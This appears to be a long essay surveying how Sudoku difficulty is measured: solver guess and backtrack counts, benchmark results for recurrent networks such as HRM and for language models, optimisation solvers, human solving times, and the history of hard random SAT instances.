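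Guess counts cannot distinguish between puzzles that need no guesses, although some of these take much more work than others. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) instead measures "chain depth", the number of rounds of deduction a program needs to solve a puzzle. In each round, the program fills in every cell that a naked or hidden single determines at that point. If there are none, it looks up one digit in the solution and continues. The number of rounds approximates the length of the longest chain of deductions in which each depends on the one before. Chain depth can rank the Kaggle puzzles, which all tie at zero guesses. But it greatly understates the work in puzzles that need search, because looking up the right digit takes only one round, while a solver without the solution might make a hundred wrong guesses first.

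### Guesses, backtracks and luck

Wang and colleagues write "search backtracks ('guesses')", as though the two were the same, but a correct guess needs no backtrack, as in the four-cell puzzle near the start. The number of guesses equals the number of backtracks plus the number of guesses still in place when the program finishes.

Counting backtracks instead of guesses makes little difference for a very hard puzzle, because only a few of a hundred guesses can be part of the solution. For easy puzzles, there can be twice as many guesses as backtracks. If a puzzle requires one choice between two digits and the program chooses at random, it always makes one guess but backtracks only half the time. The 0.45 backtracks for Sudoku-Bench could therefore mean about 0.9 guesses. t-dillon's tables list guesses, so the figures of 22 and 0.45 are not on the same scale as those in the first table.

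Luck also affects the number of guesses for a single puzzle. *Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method* (2013) reduces this effect by separating two quantities. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of guesses that can lead to the solution, so it assumes perfect luck. Its width is the number of guesses needed to confirm that there is no other solution. To confirm this, a program has to try every digit in each cell where it guesses, so the order of the digits doesn't matter.

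The width still depends on which cell the program picks when several have equally few candidates. Rotating a puzzle can change that choice, even though the rotated puzzle is logically the same. The 2013 paper therefore averages the width over 100 random runs. These variations largely cancel out in a dataset with millions of puzzles, but they may still affect the result for a collection of 100 or a claim about one "hardest" puzzle.

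### HRM's 55% and the zero scores

HRM revises an internal representation of the grid in up to 16 rounds and then outputs all the digits at once, without writing out its reasoning. After training on 1,000 puzzles, plus many altered copies of each, it solved 55% of the Sudoku-Extreme test set. In the paper's introduction, the phrase "near-perfect accuracy" on complex Sudokus comes just after the 1,000 examples, but that result is from a version trained on all 3.8 million puzzles.

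If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, a solver that handled every easy puzzle and no hard one would score 27%. In that case, HRM must have solved at least 38% of the hard puzzles (28 of the remaining 73 percentage points). A plain transformer, the standard design behind language models, solved none of the test puzzles with 1,000 training puzzles and 16.9% with the full training set. Wang and colleagues attribute the 16.9%, which is below the 27% available from easy puzzles alone, to "some easy Sudoku puzzles".

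Sudoku-Extreme does separate some kinds of network from others. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained several designs in the same way and tested them on 500 puzzles. Two transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly solved 51.4% and 48.4%, while two designs without such repetition solved almost none. Most of HRM's success therefore seems to come from repetition rather than from its hierarchical pairing of a slow and a fast module.

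Wang and colleagues gave the same test, using Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, to three language models that reason in writing before they answer: OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. All three scored 0%. The paper attributes this to the "lengthy reasoning traces" that such puzzles demand.

About a quarter of the dataset needs little or no search, including some Kaggle puzzles that can be solved with singles alone. If the language models were tested on the usual mix, their score of zero means they failed these puzzles too, so it doesn't show that search was the obstacle. The models may have lost track of the grid or reached a limit on answer length before they needed to guess. Finding out would require scoring the easy and hard puzzles separately.

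*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) goes further than the earlier papers, concluding from their zero scores that Sudoku-Extreme "resists parameter scaling", meaning that larger models do no better. But zeros are poor evidence about a trend, because when every model fails, the scores can't show whether the larger ones came closer. DeepSeek R1's zero shows only that 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were not enough in early 2025.

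With suitable training, language models can solve some Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without outside tools. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) trained small Qwen3 language models to repair a filled-in grid repeatedly. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved one test puzzle at the 34th repair. An 8-billion-parameter model solved another at the eighth and left the solution unchanged for the next 120 repairs. These are individual examples and do not give a solve rate.

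### One hundred Sudokus from Nikoli

A Japanese replication provides the clearest evidence of how much the dataset matters. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM Model to Sudoku-Bench"), downloaded the version of HRM that Wang and colleagues had trained on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 55.08% of the Sudoku-Extreme test set, which confirms the original figure. Without further training, it also solved 98 of 100 ordinary Sudokus that the publisher Nikoli had made by hand for Sudoku-Bench.

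The backtrack counts, 0.45 for the Nikoli puzzles and 22 for Sudoku-Extreme, predict the gap, so the measure that Wang and colleagues chose works as they intended here. The number of clues would not have predicted it, since the puzzles average 55.72 empty cells in Nikoli and 55.79 in Sudoku-Extreme, with a median of 56 in both.

Karasawa and Ichikawa also counted the rounds HRM took to reach the right answer. It averaged 3.3 rounds on the 98 Nikoli puzzles it solved. It solved 48 of 100 puzzles sampled from Sudoku-Extreme, averaging 5.6 rounds on those. The true difference is probably larger, since the 5.6 leaves out the 52 puzzles HRM didn't solve. On the two Nikoli puzzles it failed, HRM kept changing its answer through all 16 rounds, with 46 to 63 cells correct.

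Two reservations apply to the 98%. It comes from only 100 puzzles, so the statistical uncertainty runs from about 93% to almost 100%, still far above 55%. Karasawa and Ichikawa found none of the Nikoli puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, but they compared the grids as strings of characters, which would miss a puzzle with its digits renamed. Such duplicates seem unlikely among hand-made puzzles.

The language models did as badly on the easy set as other models had done on the hard one. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 0% and 4% of the Nikoli puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 4% when it placed one digit at a time, and averaged only 4.87 correct digits before its first mistake or its last move. Karasawa and Ichikawa limited each answer to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Gemini usually reached that limit when it had to give the whole solution at once, but it still solved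 only 2% without the limit.

So these models scored almost the same on puzzles averaging 0.45 backtracks as on puzzles averaging 22. This supports the suspicion that the zeros on Sudoku-Extreme had little to do with search. Whole-grid scoring also makes such failures look more complete than they are. A model that placed each digit correctly 95% of the time would get all 56 right in only about 6% of puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well below that accuracy, but we can't tell from a score near zero whether a model makes occasional slips or can't deduce anything.

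HRM was trained only on Sudoku, while the language models had no special training for it and could not run code, so the comparison also doesn't show that HRM reasons better than language models in general. Karasawa and Ichikawa acknowledge the difference in training.

An easier dataset doesn't always raise a network's score so much. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) trained a network on Sudoku-Extreme and tested it allowing only one step. The network solved 21.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 29.5% of a standard Sudoku set. A likely reason is that puzzles solvable without guessing still require a series of deductions, and the network can make few of them in one step.

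### Current results on Sudoku-Extreme

Later networks have nearly solved the benchmark. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) lists HRM at 55.4% on the full test set, three later networks at 75.7%, 89.9% and 91.5%, and its own network, QRR, at 97.9%. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports 95.1% on all 422,786 test puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports the highest score, 99.4%, on a sample of 1,000 test puzzles. Its network has about 32,000 parameters, compared with HRM's 27 million.

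By the same arithmetic as before, QRR must have solved at least 97% of the hard puzzles. This is much stronger evidence that QRR searches than a high score on 17-clue puzzles, because singles would not get a solver far on the hard lists, but it isn't proof. A count of 30 backtracks is the number of times tdoku backtracks after its own deductions run out, and a network may have learned deductions that tdoku lacks. QRR is also much slower than sk_bforce2. It takes a median of 1.9 seconds per puzzle on a specialised processor, while sk_bforce2 averages 55 millionths of a second on the forum list.

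Small differences between the published scores mean little, partly because some papers use the full test set and others use a sample. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) also picks its 1,000 training puzzles to represent all difficulty levels equally, which could help on the hard puzzles. Scores also vary between training runs. The network that Park and Rusch list at 91.5% reached only 83.7% when they retrained it.

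Scores also depend on when researchers stop training. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on unseen puzzles declines late in training. Researchers who report the highest accuracy reached during training will therefore give a higher score than those who report the final accuracy. Karasawa and Ichikawa cite a published 87.4% for this network, but Park and Rusch measured 75.7% with the version its developer released.

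The largest effect of this kind is on HRM's own score. HRM is trained to predict when its answer is finished, but the original evaluation did not use this signal and ran all 16 rounds. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model: A Critical Supplementary Material*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) report that accuracy rose from 55% to above 90% when they used the signal to stop the network. They attribute this to HRM often finding the solution and then spoiling it in later rounds. If they are right, the 55% figure understates how many puzzles HRM can solve. Later comparisons still list HRM at about 55% because they use the original procedure.

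### Sudoku-Bench and the first step

The Nikoli puzzles may be difficult despite their low average of 0.45 backtracks. A few months before the HRM paper appeared, Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company that created Sudoku-Bench, wrote that computers solve Sudokus by quickly trying many numbers, whereas a hand-made Nikoli puzzle contains a "beautiful idea" that makes this unnecessary. On this view, a well-made puzzle should have a low guess count, and the difficulty lies in finding the idea.

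HRM's 98% weakens that argument for ordinary Sudokus. Either the network found the ideas or, more plausibly, it solved the puzzles without them, as tdoku does. Checking only the final grid doesn't show which. But *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) describes a main set of 100 puzzles, of which only 20 are ordinary Sudokus. The set has 15 puzzles on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 and 70 on 9×9. The ordinary Sudokus are 9×9 puzzles from Nikoli, and the hosts of the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic chose the other 50 at that size. The other 80 puzzles in the set are variants with additional rules, often new ones, and many start with an empty grid. HRM can't attempt these variants because it has no way to read their rules.

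Solvers call the first real deduction in such a puzzle the break-in. Seely and colleagues explain in detail the break-in for a puzzle named Ascension, which has no given digits. Some cells contain circles with arrows, and the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Equal digits may not be a chess knight's move apart.

The break-in takes three steps. First, a given circle's digit can repeat in very few cells of a neighbouring box, all on another circle's arrow. Second, a digit on an arrow is smaller than the digit in its circle, so five of the circles must increase from the lower left to the upper right. Third, the second circle in this chain is the sum of three digits, so it is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three larger circles follow it, so it must be exactly 6, and the next three are 7, 8 and 9.

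In a video, an expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35 minutes. The puzzle has a difficulty rating of only two stars out of five. None of the language models that Seely and colleagues tested made any progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro restated the rules correctly, then began to guess and ended with a wrong solution.

A guess count would not measure what makes Ascension interesting, which is that a human solver has to notice an unstated fact that follows from the rules. Seely and colleagues concede that a program can easily solve the puzzle, as it can most variants that combine familiar rules, and they ban such tools for that reason. The program's guess count would depend on which facts the programmer had written in. One such fact is the increasing chain of circles, which follows from the puzzle's rules just as the rule about places follows from the basic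 rules of Sudoku. If the programmer added the chain, propagation would fill in four circles at once; otherwise, the program might have to search.

It is less certain whether Sudoku-Bench measures this ability, since it too checks only the answers. A model could find the solution by trial and error, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on a 6×6 puzzle after reducing the possibilities to a few. Seely and colleagues rely on the size of the larger puzzles to make trial and error impractical.

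In early tests that required the whole solution at once, o3-mini-high led with only 14 of the 100 puzzles: eleven 4×4 grids, one 6×6 and two 9×9. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5. Letting models place a few digits at a time did not help much. The most common failure was a wrong solution presented with confidence, but some attempts ended with the model giving up, and others with a claim that the puzzle lacked information.

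According to the newsletter Generative AI Art, GPT-5 then roughly doubled the record to 33% and was the first AI system to solve a 9×9 Sudoku. The second claim contradicts Seely and colleagues, who had already recorded o3-mini-high solving two 9×9 Sudokus. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko still listed GPT-5 as the leader on 9×9 puzzles, with 25.7%. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 by then, so current models can probably do better.

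The 25.7% score corresponds to solving 18 of the 70 large puzzles. Since 20 of the 70 are ordinary Sudokus, a model could reach that score without solving any 9×9 variants.

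## The same Sudokus graded by people, other solvers and neural networks

Solver effort is not just a property of the puzzle. The puzzles that need the most effort from one program are not always the ones that need the most from another, and renaming the digits can change how much effort a program needs. Williams found this in October 2026 using 32,000 puzzles, 500 at each clue count from 17 to 80, and another 64 that are much harder.

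### Two ways to write the rules

Williams gave the optimisation software HiGHS two versions of the rules. The assignment version has 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each digit in each cell, and 324 equations. One equation, for example, requires exactly one of the nine cells in row 1 to hold a 5. The natural version treats each cell as a number from 1 to 9. For each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, an extra variable records which number is larger, so the two can't be equal. Both versions allow the same completed grids.

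After a preliminary simplification, HiGHS solves an easier problem in which the variables may take fractional values. Williams proves that in the natural version of this easier problem, only the clues and the range from 1 to 9 still restrict the cells, so a 5 in every blank cell would be a valid solution. In the assignment version, the correct grid is the easier problem's only solution whenever singles can solve the puzzle. One reason is that the equations include the rule about places, which made a large difference on the 17-clue puzzles.

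HiGHS reports its work as the number of iterations it runs on these easier problems. With the assignment version, it reported no iterations for any of the 32,000 puzzles, because it did all the work in other stages. With the natural version, it took a median of about 43,000 iterations to solve a 17-clue puzzle and a maximum of 4.35 million. A researcher who graded the puzzles by iterations would therefore find them all equally easy with the assignment version, but very different in difficulty with the natural version, even among puzzles with the same number of clues.

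Changing one setting can also change which of two puzzles looks harder. The table returns to Williams's two 17-clue puzzles that singles can solve, and adds the iterations for finding the solution to those for proving it unique. All figures are for the natural version.

| Task | Preliminary simplification | First puzzle | Second puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the solution | On | 0 | 8,404 |
| Find the solution | Off | 20,452 | 15,841 |
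| Prove that it is the only one | On | 0 | 16,367 |
| Prove that it is the only one | Off | 16,681 | 26,353 |

The second puzzle takes more work except when HiGHS finds the solution without simplifying the puzzle first. A person would not need extra work to prove the solution is unique, because a solution reached entirely by forced moves must be the only one.

### Programs disagree about the hardest puzzles

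Proving that a solution is unique usually takes more work than finding it, as one would expect, since a program has to rule out every alternative. With the natural version, 1,962 of the 32,000 puzzles took HiGHS at least one iteration on either task, and 1,573 of these took more iterations for the proof. Puzzles that took more work on one task also tended to take more on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

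Williams drew the 64 harder puzzles at random from the forum list of puzzles rated above 11. None of them has a single at the start. On these puzzles, the correlation between the two tasks was 0.40 for the natural version and 0.03 for the assignment version. For CP-SAT, a solver from Google, it was 0.88 when Williams counted the choices the program made and 0.50 when Williams used the program's own estimate of its total work.

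The next table shows how closely the difficulty rankings of the 64 puzzles match across different programs and settings. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Comparison | Finding the solution | Proving that it is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment version and natural version | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Assignment version and CP-SAT | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Assignment version, simplification on and off | 0.09 | 0.46 |
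| Natural version, simplification on and off | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Turning off one option almost completely changes how the puzzles rank when the task is to find a solution, although the program and the rules stay the same. Luck is a likely reason. It affects a proof less than a search for one solution, which may be why the two settings agree better on proofs. The narrow range of difficulty among the 64 puzzles may also lower the correlations.

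These results are compatible with the agreement among t-dillon's fast programs, which ranked whole collections of puzzles. Guess counts are much more reliable for ranking collections than for deciding which of two hard puzzles is harder.

### Renamed digits and extra clues

Renaming the digits of a Sudoku leaves its logic unchanged, but the natural version treats digits as numbers, so swapping the 1s and 9s changes which cells are larger. Williams renamed the digits of 12 puzzles in 20 random ways each, and the effort varied for six of them. For one 17-clue puzzle, the uniqueness proof took from 0 to 15,563 iterations, depending on the renaming.

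Extra clues can make a puzzle harder for a program, too. Williams started with 20 puzzles of 17 clues each and added correct digits one at a time. Most additions did not change the number of iterations the natural version needed to find the solution. Of the 161 that did, 38 increased it, in one case from 5,690 to 55,415.

Some features of a puzzle do predict effort well. Clue count alone explains 34% of the variation in CP-SAT's work on the 32,000 puzzles. Adding the number of cells that singles leave empty, along with a few minor features of the clues, raises this to 95%. Most of the improvement comes from whether singles solve the puzzle completely, which they do for 29,658 of the 32,000. On the remaining puzzles, the same features explain about half of the variation, while clue count alone explains only 5%. CP-SAT's effort therefore depends on how far elementary deductions go, as it does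 for the programs t-dillon tested. That measure doesn't help predict effort on the 64 hardest puzzles, where singles make no progress.

Williams's collection also shows that a curve of difficulty against clue count can mislead. Singles solve 462 of the 500 puzzles with 23 clues but only 254 of those with 24. The difference comes from how the puzzles were made rather than from the extra clue. Williams made the puzzles with up to 23 clues by adding correct digits to 17-clue puzzles from Royle's list, much as Palm and colleagues had done, and made the others by removing digits from completed grids.

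### How long people take

Human solving times give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any program. Pelánek (2011), in *Human Problem Solving*, collected times for about 2,000 puzzles from two websites. Each puzzle was solved by an average of 131 people on fed-sudoku.eu, in about 8 minutes, and 1,307 people on sudoku.org.uk, in about 23 minutes. The second site probably has less experienced users and harder puzzles.

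People solved these puzzles online rather than in a laboratory, and some may have taken breaks. Pelánek checked whether this mattered by comparing the mean time on fed-sudoku.eu with the median and with times adjusted for each person's speed. The correlations were all above 0.93. Users of sudoku.org.uk became much faster over the first two years, so Pelánek left out the first 600 days of data. The times cover only people who finished, so they may understate the difficulty of puzzles that many people gave up on.

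Pelánek then built a model of a human player. It assumes that people avoid systematic search, prefer simple deductions and make no mistakes. The model repeats this procedure until the grid is full:

1. Look for naked and hidden singles, which the model treats as equally easy.
2. If there are any, choose one at random and fill it in.
3. If there are none, find the empty cell whose wrong digits are easiest to rule out, and fill in that cell.

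For the third step, the model tries out each wrong digit in a cell and fills in singles in random order until it reaches a contradiction. The cell's refutation score is the total number of steps needed to rule out all its wrong digits. Suppose a cell could hold 2, 5 or 8, and 5 is correct. If the 2 leads to a contradiction after three steps and the 8 after six, the score is 9. The model fills in the cell with the lowest score. In Pelánek's data, the model could always fill in at least one cell this way, so it never had to make a second guess on top of the first. Simonis had found the same for a similar one-step test on 17-clue puzzles.

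People don't necessarily reason like this, but many of the advanced techniques that players learn are shortcuts for the same kind of what-if reasoning. Pelánek also compared the model with a record of every move that about 60 people made on 15 puzzles. For most puzzles, the order in which people filled the cells had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.95 with the model's order.

### Two sources of difficulty for people

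Pelánek identifies two things that make a Sudoku slow to solve. One is the complexity of the individual steps, which the model measures by adding up the refutation scores. The other is how few steps are available at a time. A player who can fill in any of ten cells will soon find one, but a player who can fill in only two may have to search the whole grid. Pelánek measures this second factor by averaging the number of available singles over roughly the first 20 to 30 steps.

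The table shows how strongly several measures correlate with mean solving time. SER, the forum's rating scale, depends on the hardest technique a puzzle requires.

| Measure | fed-sudoku.eu, all puzzles | fed-sudoku.eu, solvable by singles | sudoku.org.uk, all puzzles | sudoku.org.uk, solvable by singles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clues | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| SER | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
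| Sum of refutation scores | 0.68 | – | 0.83 | – |
| Number of available steps | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Refutation scores and available steps | 0.74 | – | 0.88 | – |
| Both, plus SER and a similar rating | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The best measure has a correlation with solving time of 0.95 on sudoku.org.uk and 0.84 on the other site, so it accounts for about 90% and 71% of the variation. Pelánek thinks the results are better for sudoku.org.uk mainly because its puzzles vary more in difficulty. He set the combined measure's weights using half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, so these figures are not just the result of fitting the data.

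Puzzles that can be solved with singles alone all have a guess count of zero, yet people take more than twice as long on some of them as on others. The number of available steps predicts much of this variation. SER predicts it poorly, especially on sudoku.org.uk, because all these puzzles need the same one or two techniques and get nearly the same rating.

Simple search programs predict solving time much less accurately than Pelánek's model. Simulated annealing improves a filled grid by random changes, and the number of steps it takes has a correlation of 0.38 with solving time on one site and 0.39 on the other. The number of backtracking steps is an even worse predictor than the number of clues. The refutation scores also come from trial and error, but they predict solving time well. The difference is that the model uses trial and error only when it runs out of singles, and then looks for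 the contradiction that is easiest to reach. So the amount of search can be a good measure of human difficulty if the program's deductions resemble a person's.

Pelánek's 2014 paper adds a measure that doesn't imitate any human method. It removes 45 randomly chosen rules, each requiring two particular cells to differ, so the puzzle usually has many solutions. It then counts the cells that have the same digit in all of them. The correlation with solving time is 0.56 on one site and 0.61 on the other. More cells keep their digit in easy puzzles, because the remaining rules provide other ways to deduce it. This is some evidence that part of a puzzle's difficulty lies in its structure, although the measure is clearly less accurate than the model of a human player.

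### Difficulty labels on five websites

Newspapers and websites label their puzzles "easy" or "diabolical", and these labels are a tempting substitute for human data. *Project Patti* (Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan, 2025) compared these labels on 1,320 puzzles from five websites, 60 for each of 22 difficulty levels. The study used a simulated player that knows four techniques: naked singles, hidden singles, naked pairs and the X-wing. The last two eliminate candidates. When the player makes no more progress, it guesses a random digit in a random cell. Its effort is the number of times it goes through the four techniques, averaged over 50 attempts.

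Within four of the sites, the labels agreed well with this measure, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.89. But the same label can mean very different levels of difficulty on different sites. Puzzles labelled "medium" took an average of 3.4 rounds on Sudoku of the Day and 6.7 in the New York Times. "Hard" puzzles in the New York Times took an average of 13.2 rounds, more than the "diabolical" puzzles on either of the two sites that use that label.

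On the fifth site, Extreme Sudoku, the correlation was −0.002. Its five levels (Evil, Excessive, Egregious, Excruciating and Extreme) all averaged between 7.1 and 8.0 rounds, and Evil, the lowest level, had the highest average. The labels may still be meaningful. The four techniques solve at most 5% of the puzzles at any of these levels, so the simulated player depends almost entirely on guessing. If the site grades its puzzles by more advanced techniques, the simulation would not show the difference. Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan says that the discrepancy needs further testing.

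The good agreement on the other sites is also weaker evidence than it seems. Pelánek points out that computers generate and rate nearly all published puzzles, so a program whose ratings match the labels is mostly matching another program's ratings.

Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan also graded the 100 Nikoli puzzles that HRM later solved almost completely. More than half fell into the easiest third of the scale, which matches their low average number of backtracks in tdoku. The two programs work quite differently, so their agreement is further evidence that solver effort is reliable for comparing collections.

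### A network that fails with one empty cell

HRM sometimes fails on a Sudoku with one empty cell, which any competent person or search program would solve. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested HRM on completed grids from which they had removed one row or one digit. It kept a correct answer through all its rounds only about 75% of the time. On one grid with a missing row, HRM had the right answer after two rounds and then replaced it with wrong ones. On another with a single missing digit, it was wrong in every round. HRM can even change the digits given in the puzzle, because nothing in its design makes it keep them.

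Ren and Liu attribute this to HRM's training puzzles, which were mostly empty, so the model had not learned to leave a nearly finished grid unchanged. They trained a new version on the original puzzles and on copies with some of the answers filled in. This version no longer failed on the very easy puzzles, and its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 54.5% to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu also looked at how HRM solves hard puzzles. Its average error over the test set falls smoothly from round to round, but its error on a single puzzle typically stays level for many rounds and then drops to zero at once. Sometimes HRM instead reaches a wrong grid and stays there. In one example they analyse, the wrong grid had few repeated digits, and the grids between it and the solution had slightly more. A network that works by reducing repeats could easily get stuck at such a point, although Ren and Liu say it is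 too early to conclude that HRM works this way.

Ren and Liu raised HRM's accuracy at test time in two ways. First, they renamed the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, ran HRM on all the copies, translated the answers back and took a majority vote among the runs in which HRM signalled that it had finished. This raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%. Second, they took a vote among ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, which raised accuracy from 54.5% to 64.7%. Combining both methods with the improved training data gave 96.9%, so the test-time changes account for only part of that rise.

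Renaming the digits can change whether HRM solves a puzzle, which is surprising because HRM had already trained on renamed puzzles. Renaming can also change how much effort HiGHS needs when it uses the natural version of the rules.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning. They mean that it jumps to a complete grid and keeps the first stable one, whereas a guess in tdoku concerns a single cell. Some of their evidence would fit a search program equally well. A backtracking program can also seem to make no progress until shortly before it finishes, and can benefit from repeated attempts, as Norvig's random runs on one grid showed. The wrong grids on which HRM gets stuck are better evidence, because a search program that found two 5s in a row would undo a guess, while HRM can keep such a grid indefinitely.

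Ge, Liao and Poggio claim that HRM often finds the solution and then spoils it, but Ren and Liu report that, on Sudoku-Extreme's own test puzzles, HRM doesn't change a solution once it has found it. The two claims can't both be true of the same network, though the groups may have tested versions that were trained differently.

### What this means for grading by guesses

A search program that solves hard puzzles will also solve easy ones, since a program that can work through a hundred guesses can certainly fill in a single empty cell. The same is not always true of a trained network, though people who read benchmark scores tend to assume it is. HRM's accuracy followed tdoku's backtrack counts when the puzzles resembled its training data, as the comparison between the Nikoli puzzles and Sudoku-Extreme showed, but not on nearly complete grids, which need no guesses.

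A guess count also can't show how a network solved a puzzle. Renaming and voting raised HRM's accuracy by giving it more attempts at the same puzzles, with no new training and no change in their guess counts. Anyone who uses guess counts to argue that a network can search should also say how many attempts it had.

Even so, there is a strong case for grading Sudoku datasets by solver effort, because it is repeatable and very fast. When Williams reran 62 completed runs with a longer time limit, every count stayed the same. The solver sk_bforce2 averages 55 microseconds per puzzle on the forum list, and at that rate it would grade all 4.25 million puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme in about four minutes. Pelánek's human data, by contrast, represent hundreds of thousands of hours of solving.

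The most important advantage of a guess count is that it does not depend on the model under test. If someone graded puzzles by how often HRM fails on them, some grids with a single empty cell would count as hard, and HRM's failures on them would look normal. Researchers can recognise those failures as a defect only by comparing HRM with another solver. A guess count does depend on the program that produces it, but human times and model failure rates also depend on the solver, and other researchers can rerun a program.

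Anyone publishing a count should report the program, its version and settings, the deductions it makes before guessing and exactly what was counted. They should also say whether the program only had to find a solution or also had to prove it was the only one. According to Williams, t-dillon's benchmark looks for a second solution before it stops, so its guess counts include the work of proving uniqueness. The same program would make fewer guesses if it stopped at the first solution.

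Researchers should also report puzzles that the program did not finish. Williams first ran the natural version with a one-second limit, which left 2,576 of 64,000 runs incomplete, and then repeated those runs with limits of up to five minutes until all had finished. Leaving them out would have removed many of the hardest puzzles and made puzzles with few clues look easier than they are.

Averaging over several renamed copies of each puzzle and adding a second program that makes different deductions would better support claims about individual puzzles. Claims about a trained network also require the counts for its training puzzles, because HRM's strangest failures were on puzzles much easier than the ones it had trained on.

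## Random logical formulas that turned out to be easy

One can write a Sudoku as a list of logical statements, as t-dillon did. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find values that make every statement in such a list true. Computer scientists have tested search programs on SAT for much longer than on Sudoku. SAT was their standard example of a hard problem, but when they began to generate instances at random, most turned out to be easy. They needed about ten years to learn how to generate hard ones reliably.

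### A guest list with three conditions

Hayes (1997), in *Can't Get No Satisfaction*, introduces SAT with a guest list for an embassy ball. The prince wants to invite Peru or exclude Qatar. The queen wants to invite Qatar or Romania or both. The king wants to exclude Romania or Peru or both. If p, q and r stand for inviting Peru, Qatar and Romania, the three wishes make this formula:

(p OR NOT q) AND (q OR r) AND (NOT r OR NOT p)

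Each bracket is a clause, and each variable in it, plain or negated, is a literal. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true only if all its clauses are. Three variables allow eight guest lists, and two of them satisfy everyone. One has Peru and Qatar, and the other has only Romania.

A plain backtracking program might guess that p, q and r are all true, find that the king's clause fails, and backtrack to make r false. That takes three guesses. In 1960, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam suggested dealing first with any clause that has only one literal left. With this rule, the program needs only one guess, that p is true. The king's clause then contains only NOT r, so r must be false, and the queen's clause then forces q to be true. Working out forced values in this way is called constraint propagation, and it is also used to solve Sudoku.

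SAT became the standard hard problem because Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete, the first such proof for any problem. It stays NP-complete when every clause has exactly three literals (3-SAT), but a fast method exists when every clause has two (2-SAT).

### Goldberg's formulas

Around 1980, work by the computer scientist Allen Goldberg suggested that SAT was easy on average. Goldberg analysed a simplified form of Davis and Putnam's procedure on random formulas and found that its average running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the formula's size. This was compatible with Cook's theorem, which is about the hardest formulas, but it seemed to mean that hard formulas were too rare to matter.

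Franco and Paull showed in 1983 that the result depended on how Goldberg generated the formulas. Goldberg built each clause by choosing at random whether to include each variable plain, include it negated or leave it out. The probabilities stay the same as the number of variables grows, so the clauses get longer, and long clauses are easy to satisfy because one true literal is enough. Suppose each of 50 variables is equally likely to appear plain, negated or not at all. A clause then has about 33 literals, and random values make all of them false only about once in 640 million tries. Setting the variables by coin toss will almost certainly satisfy 200 such clauses on the first attempt.

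Shorter clauses don't necessarily make such formulas harder. *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems* (Franco, 1984) reports that two trivial methods settle almost all formulas from this kind of generator, except in a narrow range of settings. One tries random values until the formula is true. The other looks for an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, so a formula that contains one has no solution. The generator produces an empty clause when it happens to leave out every variable.

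The next table applies this to formulas with 50 variables and 200 clauses. The formulas in the first three rows come from a generator like Goldberg's with different settings, and those in the last row have exactly three literals in every clause.

| Literals per clause | Chance that random values satisfy the formula | Expected number of empty clauses |
|---|---|---|
| About 33 on average | Over 99.9999% | 0 |
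| 10 on average | 36% | 0.003 |
| 3 on average | Practically none | 9 |
| Exactly 3 | 1 in 400 billion | 0 |

All four kinds of formula have the same number of variables and clauses, and the last two also have the same average clause length, but neither trivial method works on formulas with exactly three literals per clause. Franco therefore recommended using fixed-length clauses to generate non-trivial instances. According to the 1984 report, random formulas are hardest when about half of them have a solution, which for 3-SAT happens at roughly four clauses per variable.

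A set of formulas that is easy on average can also contain very hard ones. Gent and Walsh (1994) studied a generator similar to Goldberg's and confirmed that its formulas are typically easy. But they found that occasional formulas from supposedly easy regions can be orders of magnitude harder than those from the region where formulas are typically hard.

### Where the hard instances are

Researchers on graph colouring had a similar experience. The task is to colour the points of a network with K colours so that no two connected points match. (A Sudoku is a colouring problem with 81 points and nine colours.) Earlier authors had called graph colouring "almost always easy". Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, first simplified their networks using rules that involve no guessing. One rule removes any point with fewer than K neighbours, since a colour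 will always be left for it. They also built some networks by hand that they expected to be hard, but the rules reduced every one to a trivial case.

Cheeseman and colleagues then generated random networks that the rules could not simplify any further. For three colours, search effort rose sharply at about 5.4 connections per point, where the networks also change from almost always colourable to almost never colourable. They argued that earlier researchers had found colouring easy because their networks, once simplified, rarely fell near this threshold. They also found a peak in search effort for SAT, but could produce really hard formulas only by translating colouring problems.

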